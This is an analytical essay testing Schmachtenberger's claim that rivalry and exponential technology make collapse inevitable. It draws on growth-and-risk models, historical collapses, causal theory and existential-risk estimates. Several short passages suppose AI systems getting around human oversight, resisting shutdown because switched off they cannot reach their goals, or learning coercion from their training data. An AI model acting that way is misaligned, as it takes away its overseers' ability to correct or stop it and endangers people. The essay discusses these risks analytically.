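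Exponential growth therefore matters less for sudden catastrophes than for accumulated harm. In one version of the model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of economic growth and AI, the annual hazard rises only with the logarithm of consumption. Suppose consumption grows by 3 percent a year, and the hazard starts at 0.2 percent and gains 0.2 percentage points each time consumption multiplies by about 2.7. After 200 years, consumption would be nearly 400 times as large, but the hazard would be only about 1.4 percent a year. Even so, the chance of surviving those 200 years would be about 20 percent.

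Nobody knows which row of the table describes the real world. The hazard may rise as more people acquire the means of mass destruction, or fall as defences improve. The record since 1945 does not settle the question, because the chance of getting through those 81 years without a catastrophe would be 85 percent with a constant hazard of 0.2 percent a year, and still 44 percent with a hazard of 1 percent.

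### When faster growth lowers the risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that, even if technology is dangerous, slowing its development can increase the total risk. In the simplest version of their model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology, so the longer the world stays at a level, the more risk it faces there.

Suppose the world must pass through a dangerous period, with a hazard of 0.2 percent a year, before it reaches safety. If the period lasts 100 years, the chance of survival is 82 percent. If technology advances twice as fast, the period lasts 50 years and the chance rises to 90 percent. If technology stops advancing partway, the danger continues and a catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the same point about a shock that returned the world to 1924. The hazard might be lower at first, but people would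 have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

This version gives no reason to expect that safety lies ahead, so they add a planner who can give up consumption to reduce the danger. The hazard is now

δ = δ̄Aᵅxᵝ,

where δ̄ is a constant, A is the most people could consume with the technology they have, and x is the share they actually consume. The rest pays for safety, including the cost of banning profitable but dangerous products. The exponent α determines how quickly technology raises the hazard, and β determines how strongly safety measures reduce it.

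Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α. In their numerical example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people spend the whole gain on safety, consumption stays the same and the hazard is multiplied by 2 × (1/2)², or one half. If the exponents were swapped, the factor would be 2² × 1/2, and the hazard would double. Schmachtenberger's conclusion would then follow, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer no evidence that β is greater than α. They assume it because otherwise nobody could avoid a catastrophe without cutting consumption towards zero. Aschenbrenner warned in his original paper that a catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish quickly.

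The planner must also be willing to pay for safety. This depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Each doubling of consumption divides the value of one more dollar by 2 to the power γ. Early on, the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rises. Later, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more, so the planner spends heavily and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the pattern in which pollution rises and then falls as a country gets richer. If γ is greater than 1, as they think the evidence suggests, the hazard falls exponentially and survival is possible. A catastrophe is certain if γ is exactly 1, because the hazard falls only in inverse proportion to time, or if γ is below 1, because the hazard levels off.

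In their example, γ is 1.5. The hazard is now about 0.1 percent a year and starts to fall in about 25 years, and the chance of lasting survival is 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of these values for clarity, so the result is an illustration rather than a forecast. In a new version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

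Faster growth may not help if the danger comes from inventing technologies rather than from having them. Suppose the yearly hazard is proportional to the speed of development raised to the power ζ, and policy doesn't respond. Doubling the speed halves the time spent on any stretch of development. If ζ is 1, the yearly hazard doubles, so the total risk stays the same. If ζ is 2, the yearly hazard quadruples and the total risk doubles. If ζ is one half, the total risk falls by about 29 percent. If all the danger comes from new inventions, stopping development is safest because people never face the risks of later inventions.

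Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which safety improves independently of other technology. The hazard is A(t)/(1 + t)², where the divisor represents this improvement. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of lasting survival is 14 percent, but if A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and lasting survival is impossible. Growth can also draw researchers away from safety work, an effect that *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) takes from a model by the economist Charles Jones.

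A delay can therefore reduce risk if people use it well. Gan models an AI laboratory that first puts all its computing power into safety research and then repeats its original path of development. In his scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. The scenario relies on other people's judgements about the danger, and the 8 percent figure holds only if safety research is productive enough.

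Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since growth lowers risk in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter's response to the newer version of their paper, goes further and concludes that risk "is outrun".

### What rivalry does to the model

Schmachtenberger would object that the world has no single planner. If ten equal countries each produce a tenth of the hazard and count only their own losses, each has a tenth as much reason to pay for safety. By a rough calculation with the same parameters, the hazard then keeps rising for about another century before it falls, and the chance of lasting survival drops from 65 percent to about 10 percent. That drop is disastrous, but the chance stays above zero because each country still gets richer and eventually finds that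 protecting its own people is worth the cost.

Fear of conquest is a more serious problem. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an early draft, a critic argues that countries may pay for war and dangerous technology because they fear conquest, no matter how rich they are. If a country that spends more on safety loses its independence to one that spends less, growing wealth will not make the survivors more careful. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can overturn their result. Their model shows how a civilization could escape self-termination, but not whether rivals would let one another do so.

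The philosopher David Thorstad criticized an early version for a different reason. According to a summary of his argument, that version tied risk to consumption, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from technological growth. The 2024 version makes the hazard depend directly on technology, and its authors think it survives the criticism, but it still depends on the assumption that safety measures can outpace danger.

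### How earlier civilizations ended

Schmachtenberger also appeals to history. He told Future Thinkers that the early civilizations disappeared because they "led to their own self-termination". In his conversation with Rutt, he cited the archaeologist Joseph Tainter, among others, for the view that internal decay brought them down.

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), Tainter argued that societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers and specialists. Early additions bring large benefits, but later ones cost more and achieve less. Eventually a society has few resources left for a crisis, and people may be better off without the costly structure. Rome, for example, steadily reduced the silver in its coins as it struggled to pay its armies. This theory doesn't depend on exponential technology or ruined soil, and Tainter thought that a new source of energy could postpone the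 decline.

Part of Tainter's argument strongly supports Schmachtenberger. Tainter argued that a state among equally strong rivals cannot simply become less complex, because a neighbour would take it over. All of them must keep spending on complexity, however poor the returns, until they are exhausted together. This is a multipolar trap, and Tainter thought it meant that any future collapse would be global.

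Luke Kemp, who studies collapse at Cambridge, also partly agrees with Schmachtenberger. In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp (2025) argues that societies built on domination "contain the seeds of their own demise". According to a review by Ikenberry (2026), the causes Kemp identifies include territorial overreach, inequality, corruption, environmental damage and poor leadership.

But Kemp distinguishes the end of a state from the collapse of a society, in which government, the economy and population all break down quickly and for a long time. States have lasted 326 years on average, and empires of more than a million square kilometres only 155. He writes that all past states have ended, but most did not end in societal collapse. The city of Cahokia, near the Mississippi, came closest to disappearing completely. It lost half its people within 50 years, and its inhabitants eventually abandoned it, but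 much of its culture continued in other Native American communities.

In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) used hazard rates to study how a state's risk of ending changes with age. They analysed 324 pre-modern states from a period of five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. The risk rose during a state's first 200 years and then levelled off, which allowed some states to last for millennia. If states gradually destroyed the conditions for their own survival, the risk should have kept rising. The early rise suggests that something weakens young states from within, but the researchers did not identify the mechanism.

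Every old state has ended, but that doesn't show why. If states have the same chance of ending every year, an average life of 326 years implies a yearly chance of about 0.3 percent, and only about 5 percent of states would last 1,000 years. All would eventually end even if each one fell purely through bad luck.

Individual cases are more informative. The first four in the table are Schmachtenberger's own examples, and the Inca are added for comparison.

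| Case | Internal pressures | External pressures | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Maya cities, 9th century | Wars between cities, forest clearance | Severe droughts | Cities farther north; millions still speak Mayan languages |
| Sumer, about 2000 BCE | Irrigation probably left salt in some fields | Attacks by neighbours | Babylon and later Mesopotamian states |
| Western Roman Empire, 5th century | Civil wars, weak finances | Invasions | The eastern empire, for almost another 1,000 years |
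| Byzantium, 1453 | Civil wars in the 14th century | Crusaders, plague, Ottoman conquest | The Orthodox church; Constantinople as an imperial capital |
| Inca Empire, 1530s | A war over the succession | Smallpox, Spanish conquest | Quechua, with about 10 million speakers |

Sumer is probably the best example of an economy damaging its own land, though historians disagree about how much salt in the soil mattered. Byzantium is a poor example of a civilization ending itself, because it lasted more than a thousand years and fell to a foreign army.

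Schmachtenberger could answer that outside shocks only bring down societies that are already weak. Timothy Kohler, an archaeologist who worked on the study of state lifespans, says that droughts and catastrophes are often "just triggers", whose effect depends on a society's internal condition. But according to the University of Exeter's account of the study, some societies survived crises and lasted much longer, though they had to reinvent themselves to do so.

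A better defence is that a global civilization has no outsiders. When the Ottomans took Constantinople, one state destroyed another and prospered. If two nuclear powers destroyed each other today, both would belong to the civilization that ended. Climate shocks were bad luck for earlier societies, but people now cause much of the change in climate. The distinction between conquest, climate shock and self-destruction is therefore less useful for thinking about the future than about the past.

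However, this defence makes history weaker evidence for a law. No ancient empire had exponential technology or nuclear weapons, so none of them tested the argument about rivalry and exponential power. Schmachtenberger stresses that today's civilization differs in kind from all earlier ones, which makes their fates a poorer guide to ours.

### What "inexorably" would require

To justify the word "inexorably", Schmachtenberger would have to show that nothing can reduce harm per unit of power, or the hazard of catastrophe, fast enough to prevent collapse while rivalry continues. Treaties on ozone and nuclear weapons have reduced particular dangers among governments that remained rivals. He has not ruled out that the total hazard will keep falling, though these successes do not prove that it will. If he counted every such success as a step towards removing rivalry, any civilization that survived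 would by definition have "addressed" its generator functions, and his prediction could never be wrong.

A claim that collapse is inevitable also needs a time limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that humanity's chance of extinction from natural disasters is less than one in 870,000 each year. If that chance stayed constant, extinction would be certain in the end, but probably not for hundreds of thousands of years. A prediction of collapse matters to people now only if it applies to the next few centuries.

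Schmachtenberger has a more defensible version of the claim. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that observers from another planet would think humanity would probably destroy itself, and that avoiding this would require rapid progress in the social means of guiding technology. On this view, a catastrophe is likely if power keeps growing, rivals keep using it much as they do now, and the means of control improve too slowly. The argument does not depend on a law, drawn from cases such as Rome, that every civilization must collapse.

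Kemp similarly thinks that "self-termination is most likely", as Tangermann reports in *Rude Awakening*, which is a claim about probability. He counts at least a dozen times the world has come close to nuclear war, and these near misses are better evidence of a serious hazard than the age of Sumer or Byzantium.

The conditional claim is frightening enough to justify a great deal of effort, but it doesn't show that civilization can survive only if rivalry ends. In the illustrative example, if the hazard falls by 1 percent a year instead of rising by 1 percent, the chance of surviving 200 years increases from 28 to 84 percent, whether or not people have stopped competing.

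## Whether every major risk can be traced to these causes

Schmachtenberger could be right that a few causes lie behind every major risk people create, even if he is wrong that collapse is certain. If his list of causes is complete, a civilization that removed them would face only natural disasters, but if the list has gaps, people could rebuild their whole society and still be killed by a risk with another cause.

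### What "generates" can mean

When Schmachtenberger says that the causes he identifies generate the risks, he could mean that they are necessary, that they are sufficient, or that they contribute in some weaker way. A cause is necessary if the risk cannot arise without it, and sufficient if it produces the risk on its own.

In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), the philosopher J. L. Mackie points out that many things people call causes are neither necessary nor sufficient for their effects. Suppose investigators blame a house fire on a short circuit. The short circuit wasn't necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It wasn't sufficient either, because the house would not have caught fire without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right place. But the short circuit, the flammable material and the lack of a sprinkler were enough together, and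 without the short circuit the other two would have been harmless. Mackie calls such a cause an INUS condition, an "insufficient but necessary part" of a set of conditions that is itself "unnecessary but sufficient".

In his notation, a result happens if and only if (AX or Y) is true, where A is the cause in question, X is the other conditions it needs, and Y is every other way of getting the same result. Eating sweets is a cause of tooth decay in this sense, but people who never eat sweets can also get bad teeth, so banning sweets would only reduce tooth decay. The yellow fever virus isn't sufficient to cause yellow fever, because it needs a victim without immunity, but nobody gets the disease without the virus, so eradicating it would end yellow fever.

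Rivalry isn't sufficient for a catastrophe, since bakeries compete every day without causing one. Schmachtenberger accounts for this by describing rivalry as "multiplied by exponential technology". For his list of causes to be complete, every other combination of conditions sufficient for a catastrophe must also include at least one cause on the list. Any one cause could still be absent from some catastrophes.

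Mackie also notes that a cause has to make a difference within some range of cases, which he calls the causal field. If every man in a group has had the same dose of radiation, the radiation can't explain why only some of them developed cancer. People became able to destroy civilization only in the last century, because of technology. Rivalry can't explain that change, since it has run through all of recorded history. We can't tell whether rivalry separates technological civilizations that survive from those that don't, because we know of only one, and it has always been rivalrous. Individual risks are easier to examine.

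### Removing one factor at a time

A simple test is to remove one factor from a case, keep everything else the same, and ask whether the risk remains. In the table, "without rivalry" means nobody plays rivalrous games, in Schmachtenberger's broad sense. "Without growth" means the world economy never grew beyond its size in 1900, although people kept inventing things. "Without powerful technology" means people have only the tools of 1750. The answers are judgements, and some are debatable.

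| Risk | Without rivalry | Without growth | Without powerful technology | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war by choice | Gone | Remains | Gone | Governments go to war to gain something or to avoid losing it |
| Nuclear war by false alarm | Nearly gone | Remains | Gone | Warning systems fail anyway, but only rivals keep missiles ready to fire within minutes |
| Severe climate change | Smaller | Much smaller | Gone | People want heat and transport even without competing; at the 1900 rate, fossil fuels would have released about a sixth as much carbon dioxide by now |
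| Ozone loss from chemicals thought safe | Remains | Smaller | Gone | Nobody suspected the harm for 46 years |
| Laboratory leak | Smaller | Remains | Gone | Vaccine research can require dangerous germs, and careful people make mistakes |
| Attack by a group that wants mass death | Depends on the definition | Remains | Gone | Attackers who expect to die with everyone else are not trying to get ahead |
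| Misaligned AI from a single cautious developer | Remains | Remains | Gone | A developer can misjudge its own system without any competitor |
| Lasting totalitarian rule | Smaller in some ways, larger in others | Remains | Smaller | Rulers gain at others' expense, but rival states can also overthrow them |
| Natural pandemic | Remains | Smaller | Remains | Germs pass from animals to people; large farms and air travel help them spread |
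| Asteroid or supervolcano | Remains | Remains | Remains | People don't cause these, and need technology to defend against them |

Rivalry is close to necessary only for the two kinds of nuclear war. For most other human-made risks, it at most makes the outcome more likely without being necessary. Growth matters mainly for environmental damage, where Schmachtenberger's second cause is already strongest.

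Powerful technology is the only factor that nearly every human-made case requires. That seems a good reason to list it as a cause rather than a multiplier, but it isn't enough on its own, because every human-made risk also requires people. Knowing that a condition is necessary is useful only if somebody could remove it without losing more than they gained. Giving up modern technology would not meet that standard, because farmers with the tools of 1750 could not feed eight billion people.

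### The 1983 false alarm

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was false because a real attack would probably have involved far more than five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. He reported a malfunction to his superiors. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

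The false alarm fits Schmachtenberger's analysis, even though nobody had chosen to attack anyone. The Soviet Union had built the satellites because it feared a surprise attack, and it kept missiles ready for the same reason. Relations were also unusually bad. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. Without rivalry, the reflection off the clouds would have been a harmless technical problem. His method works best in cases like this, where it finds a common cause behind two risks that look quite different.

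Rivalry was not the only necessary part, however. The danger also depended on a flaw in the satellite system and on missiles that commanders could launch within minutes. Analysts believe that China stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles for decades, although it had powerful rivals throughout. A country that does this can't retaliate within minutes of a false alarm. So even where rivalry is necessary, governments may be able to remove most of the danger by changing another condition, and that may be much easier than ending rivalry. (It is also unclear how close the world came to war, because Petrov's superiors might have waited for confirmation even if he had reported an attack.)

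### Accidents without competitors

Ozone loss is the clearest counterexample to the two-cause list of 2018, since CFCs could have caused it without any competition. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the chemist Paul Crutzen said that if industry had developed similar compounds with bromine instead of chlorine, an ozone hole would have appeared everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before anyone knew enough to identify the cause. Competition didn't create the danger, but it later affected how long the damage lasted, as manufacturers resisted controls and governments had to negotiate the Montreal Protocol.

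Laboratory leaks can happen with or without rivalry. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. That leak depended on rivalry, because the Soviet Union was making anthrax as a weapon. In 1978, smallpox killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked in the same building as a smallpox research laboratory at the University of Birmingham. An official inquiry concluded that the virus had come from the laboratory, though how it reached her is still disputed. The scientists there were studying smallpox to help eradicate it. A society without rivalry would have no weapons plants, but its scientists would still study diseases, and pathogens could still escape from their laboratories.

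A developer without competitors could also build a misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its makers didn't intend. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of possible causes, describes how a highly capable system might get around human oversight and transform the environment in ways that kill everyone, because nothing in its goals protects people. Having no rivals would help, since the developer could do its safety research first, as in Gan's model, but it could still misjudge the system.

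Schmachtenberger could reply that rivalry gets in through the training data. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, argue that language models learn coercion from the written record of human bargaining and conflict, and can reproduce it in situations where people have used it. They add that much of the record is cooperative, which is why the models are usually helpful. If this is right, even a lone developer's model would inherit some of humanity's rivalry. But this reply wouldn't explain the danger from a system that learned mainly by trial and error. Such a system might resist being shut down because it can't achieve its goal while switched off, even if it had never learned from records of human conflict.

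### Malice and tyranny

A terrorist who wants to rule the survivors is clearly playing a rivalrous game. Someone who believes that everyone should die, and expects to die too, isn't trying to gain an advantage in any ordinary sense. Counting the satisfaction of that wish as a gain would make any deliberate harm rivalrous by definition.

Schmachtenberger's better answer is that a rivalrous society produces more dangerous people. On The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt said that 0.5 to 2 percent of people in essentially every society are sociopaths. Schmachtenberger replied that governments and large companies attract and reward such people, and that the trait would be less common where it brought no advantage. Rutt was not convinced, because anthropologists seem to find sociopaths almost everywhere.

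Half a percent of the world's population is about 40 million people, so a better society that reduced that number by nine-tenths would still have 4 million sociopaths. Almost none of them would ever want to kill at random, but people who aren't sociopaths can also commit mass murder for a belief. Schmachtenberger's remedy would have to prevent nearly every case to make very cheap weapons of mass destruction safe.

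Lasting totalitarian rule could be an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes three kinds of dystopia: those that people don't want but can't coordinate to escape, those that a small group forces on the rest, and those that people want because they are mistaken about what is good. The first is a multipolar trap, and the second is an obvious case of rivalry. But the third can arise without rivalry, because people can sincerely agree on a terrible idea.

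Rivalry between states can protect people from tyranny. Foreign armies ended Nazi rule in Germany and Khmer Rouge rule in Cambodia. Schmachtenberger expects a surveillance state to fail because it would invent too little to keep up with other states, but a world government would have no such competition. It would still have rivals inside it. He told Rutt that a dictator has to please his immediate subordinates, who could overthrow him, and that they have to please theirs. This makes a tyranny corrupt but also less secure. If the dictator's subordinates stopped competing and cooperated loyally, his rule might last longer.

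### The unilateralist's curse

People can also cause disasters while trying to help everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe situations in which any one of several actors could take a step that affects them all. The actors care only about the common good but estimate the value of the step differently. If each acts on its own judgement, the most optimistic one decides for the whole group.

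Let V be the true value of the step. Each of N actors estimates it as V plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the chance that an error is below x, one actor correctly rejects a harmful step with probability F(−V). The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is therefore

P = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

Suppose the step's true value, V, is −1 and the errors in the actors' estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor takes the harmful step 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one actor takes it rises to about 50 percent with four actors and 97 percent with twenty, even though no actor is selfish and their estimates are right on average.

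Bostrom and colleagues imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide the risks are too great, and one goes ahead. They also give the real case of Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia who imported a dozen or two rabbits from England in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many others could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

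The curse is a serious problem for Schmachtenberger's remedy as well as his list. He wants people to stop hiding true information, and he blames rivalry for most secrecy. Sharing information would correct some errors, but Bostrom and colleagues note that well-informed people often still disagree, and that in some cases they disagree about whether to release the information. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had chosen to keep it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. A more open society would give people fewer selfish reasons to keep secrets, but it would also let more people act on dangerous knowledge, which raises N.

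Actors can reduce the problem while still using their own judgement if they become more cautious when many others could take the same step. In one version of the model, the best rule for each of four actors is to go ahead only if they estimate the step's value to be above 1. The chance that somebody takes a step worth −1 then falls from about 50 to about 9 percent, while a step worth +1 still goes ahead 94 percent of the time. This requires a habit of deferring to others who have held back, which people could lack even if they trusted one another completely.

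### How much of the risk the list covers

A list could miss several cases and still cover most of the danger. Ord's estimates, the best known for this kind of comparison, give his judgement of the chance that each source will cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years.

| Source | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
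| Other human-made risks, including dystopias | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All natural risks | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

Schmachtenberger excludes natural risks, which on these figures make up only about 0.06 percent of the total. Ord says that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, but even if the natural risk were three times higher and the total three times lower, the share would be only about half a percent. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports Ord's main reason for thinking that natural risk is fairly low. Humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries, and if nature had posed a 1 percent risk in each, the chance of surviving this long would have been about 2 in a billion.

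The exclusion of natural risks is imprecise. MichaelA's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020) notes that Ord doesn't count naturally arising pandemics as natural risks, because changes in society and technology affect how they start and spread. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also cite the researcher Seth Baum's warning that our ancestors' survival is weak evidence of how modern systems would cope with the same dangers. For example, an eruption like one that hunters survived could break the supply chains that cities depend on.

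The rest of the table is a bigger problem for Schmachtenberger's analysis. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage fit the 2018 list best, but together they make up less than 2 percent of Ord's total risk estimate. Nearly all the rest comes from AI, engineered germs, and miscellaneous or unknown risks. Rivalry probably contributes to many of these, through arms races and rushed work, but it isn't obviously necessary for them. Ord's figure for AI doesn't help settle whether it is necessary because, as MichaelA notes, it's unclear whether the figure covers only systems that escape control or also systems that obey a power-hungry owner.

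Nobody can test Schmachtenberger's list of causes against unforeseen dangers, so checking known cases can't show that the list is complete. To show that, he would need an argument from the nature of human action.

Newer estimates are more favourable to him. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at about 1 percent. Nuclear war accounted for about 0.07 percentage points of that, and natural causes other than disease for about 0.004. They gave a 9 percent chance to a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 4 percent chance to one caused by nuclear war. Medians for separate questions don't add up exactly, but on these figures rivalry appears to be necessary for something like half of the catastrophic risk and a much smaller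 part of the extinction risk.

In *The Precipice revisited* (2024), Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen since he wrote the book and that the risk of nuclear war had risen, partly because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. All such numbers are informed guesses. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report criticism that Ord's estimates for climate change and engineered pandemics are too high. However, the risks that best fit the 2018 list would become the main ones only if his total were wrong by a large factor, mostly because of errors in his estimates for AI and pandemics.

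### Other ways to divide the risks

Schmachtenberger's list deals mostly with how disasters begin. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) also covers how a disaster grows to a global scale and how it reaches everyone. People can prevent a disaster from starting, respond before it spreads, or be resilient enough for some to survive. Extinction requires all three defences to fail. If prevention fails 10 percent of the time, response fails in 10 percent of those cases, and resilience fails in 1 percent of what remains, the chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000. Halving any one of these failure rates halves that chance.

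This explains why a cause can be very dangerous and still be unlikely to kill everyone. Rivalry might make nuclear war likely, but for humanity to go extinct, the survivors on distant islands would also have to die. The scheme is less helpful for explaining why several defences are weak at once, which rivalry could plausibly explain. During the Covid-19 pandemic, rich countries bought far more vaccine than they needed while poorer ones waited. Competition can weaken the response to a germ even if it played no part in the germ's origin.

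Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, start from the critical systems that people need to stay alive, such as a working food supply. They then ask how damage to a system spreads around the world, and why people fail to prevent or limit it. An asteroid, a supervolcano and a nuclear war have very different origins, but each could fill the upper air with dust or soot, block sunlight and ruin harvests. A government that stores food, or learns to produce it with little sunlight, prepares for all three. Nobody would find this connection by asking whether rivalry caused the darkness. It also matters a great deal in practice, because ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a model in which more than 5 billion people could die after a war between Russia and the United States. (Another team expects much less soot.)

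*No Place to Hide?* starts from defences, comparing how well different regions could withstand catastrophes that include nuclear war, pandemics, eruptions and large cyberattacks. Isolation, self-sufficiency, good government and decentralization help against many of these dangers, though no place is safe from all of them. These factors also conflict, since an isolated country may depend on trade for its fuel or medicine. To explain why the number of nuclear weapons grows or shrinks while the number of asteroids stays about the same, we need to know what people are competing over, which a map of safe places doesn't show.

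*Global Polycrisis* (Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) is closer to Schmachtenberger's interests. It distinguishes stresses, which build up slowly, from triggers, which are sudden events that push a weakened system into crisis. Crises in different systems can be linked because they share a stress, because one sets off another, or because they feed back on each other. For example, Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 raised food and energy prices in countries that already had heavy debts from the pandemic. This framework explains why a crisis comes when it does and why several may come together, which Schmachtenberger's causes can't explain by themselves. It also better explains how many moderate problems can lead to collapse. His causes, however, offer a reason why stresses such as debt and pollution keep building up after people have noticed them.

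Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, propose another common factor: how well groups combine what their members know. They think treating every group failure as a coordination problem like the prisoner's dilemma is too narrow. Ozone loss supports their view, because a small network of scientists discovered the danger and kept pressing until governments reacted. The unilateralist's curse is also partly a failure to combine judgements. Schmachtenberger came close to this view when he restated his causes on Future Thinkers as social incoherence, but he put rivalry first in his written list. Much of the direct evidence on collective intelligence comes from small groups doing set tasks, so it's uncertain how far it applies to governments.

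*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses seven characteristics to describe AI risks alone, including whether anyone intends the harm and whether it comes from one agent or from several interacting. Attributing risks to rivalry obscures these two distinctions. One person can cause deliberate harm without any competitor, while several competing companies can cause harm that none of them intends. The difference matters when choosing safeguards, because those designed to stop a malicious user would do little about a race between companies.

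### What the third cause covers

Schmachtenberger's best reply to the counterexamples is the cause he added in 2019, that breaking is easier than building and that narrow solutions create larger problems. The claim about narrow solutions fits ozone loss and a vaccine laboratory that releases the disease it was meant to prevent. It also describes almost exactly the mistake of a developer who trains an AI system on a poor measure of what people want. The claim about breaking covers attackers who want mass death. With all three causes, every human-made case in the table can at least plausibly be traced to one of them.

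But most successful inventions are narrow solutions too. Seat belts reduce injuries in car crashes, and their designers didn't study how the belts would affect rivers or elections.

Suppose that 1 in 100 inventions does serious harm. If 60 percent of the harmful ones and 10 percent of the rest came from a race between competitors, then learning that an invention came from such a race would raise the chance of harm from 1 percent to about 6 percent. If 95 percent of both groups are narrow solutions, learning that an invention is a narrow solution would leave the chance at 1 percent. These numbers are invented, but Schmachtenberger would need real figures of this kind to show that narrowness is a warning sign.

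His 2023 version, in which people are skilled at reaching goals but lack the wisdom to choose good ones, is broader still. Malice, carelessness and ignorance can all count as a lack of wisdom. So can a failure to build defences against an asteroid, so this version would include the natural disasters that the 2018 wording leaves out. No disaster could count against it, because any disaster would be taken as proof that people had not been wise enough. Ozone loss, however, counts against the two-cause list.

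The third cause would be more useful with a rule for which narrow solutions are dangerous. One possible rule covers any product that spreads around the world before people have measured its effects and that nobody can take back. The most common CFCs fit because they stay in the air for roughly 50 to 100 years. Chlorinated drinking water doesn't, because a town that finds a problem can stop adding chlorine. Regulators could apply this rule to new products in advance, and they would learn something if it proved wrong. But the rule would not cover a totalitarian government or smallpox escaping from a laboratory, so Schmachtenberger would need more causes to make the list complete again.

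## Advanced AI as an accelerant of each cause

Schmachtenberger treats most uses of artificial intelligence (AI) as accelerants of other risks rather than listing them as separate risks. In the 2023 conversation with Hagens on organism.earth, he named engineered pandemics, wars set off by extreme weather, and pollution from mines and pesticides as risks within the metacrisis, and called AI "an accelerant to all of them". An accelerant strengthens existing causes of risk, whether or not it is also a risk itself. On this view, companies, armies and governments already pursue narrow goals at other people's expense, and AI makes them better at it.

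Schmachtenberger made an exception for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do nearly any intellectual task that people can. An AGI that had its own goals and that nobody could switch off would be one more risk within the metacrisis.

The difference between an accelerant and an extra risk is easy to write down. Let λ₁, λ₂, …, λₖ be the yearly hazards from existing dangers. With AI, the total hazard becomes

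λ = m₁λ₁ + m₂λ₂ + … + mₖλₖ + a,

where each m is the factor by which AI raises or lowers one danger, and a is the hazard from AI that escapes control. Schmachtenberger thinks AI accelerates the metacrisis "on every dimension", so he expects every m to be above 1. If four dangers each carried a hazard of 0.05 percent a year, an AI that doubled them all would add 0.2 percentage points, four times as much as a fifth danger of the same size. But AI could also raise some of these hazards and lower others.

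### How an obedient AI could do harm

In Schmachtenberger's argument, an AI can cause harm while following its instructions. An organization that builds AI gives it goals that serve the organization, such as profit for a company or security for an army. An AI instructed to raise GDP could do so through war and addiction. Adding inequality and carbon emissions to the target would rule out some of this, but Schmachtenberger argued that no finite list of measures can cover everything that matters. A powerful enough system will therefore improve the listed measures in ways that harm whatever the list omits.

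AI is also unusually versatile. Unlike a nuclear weapon, it can help its owner design drones, medicines, and the chips that run better AI. People who develop it for one purpose also make it cheaper to use for other purposes. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) describes how Urbina and colleagues altered a program for finding medicines so that it searched for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of them, and making such chemicals is difficult.

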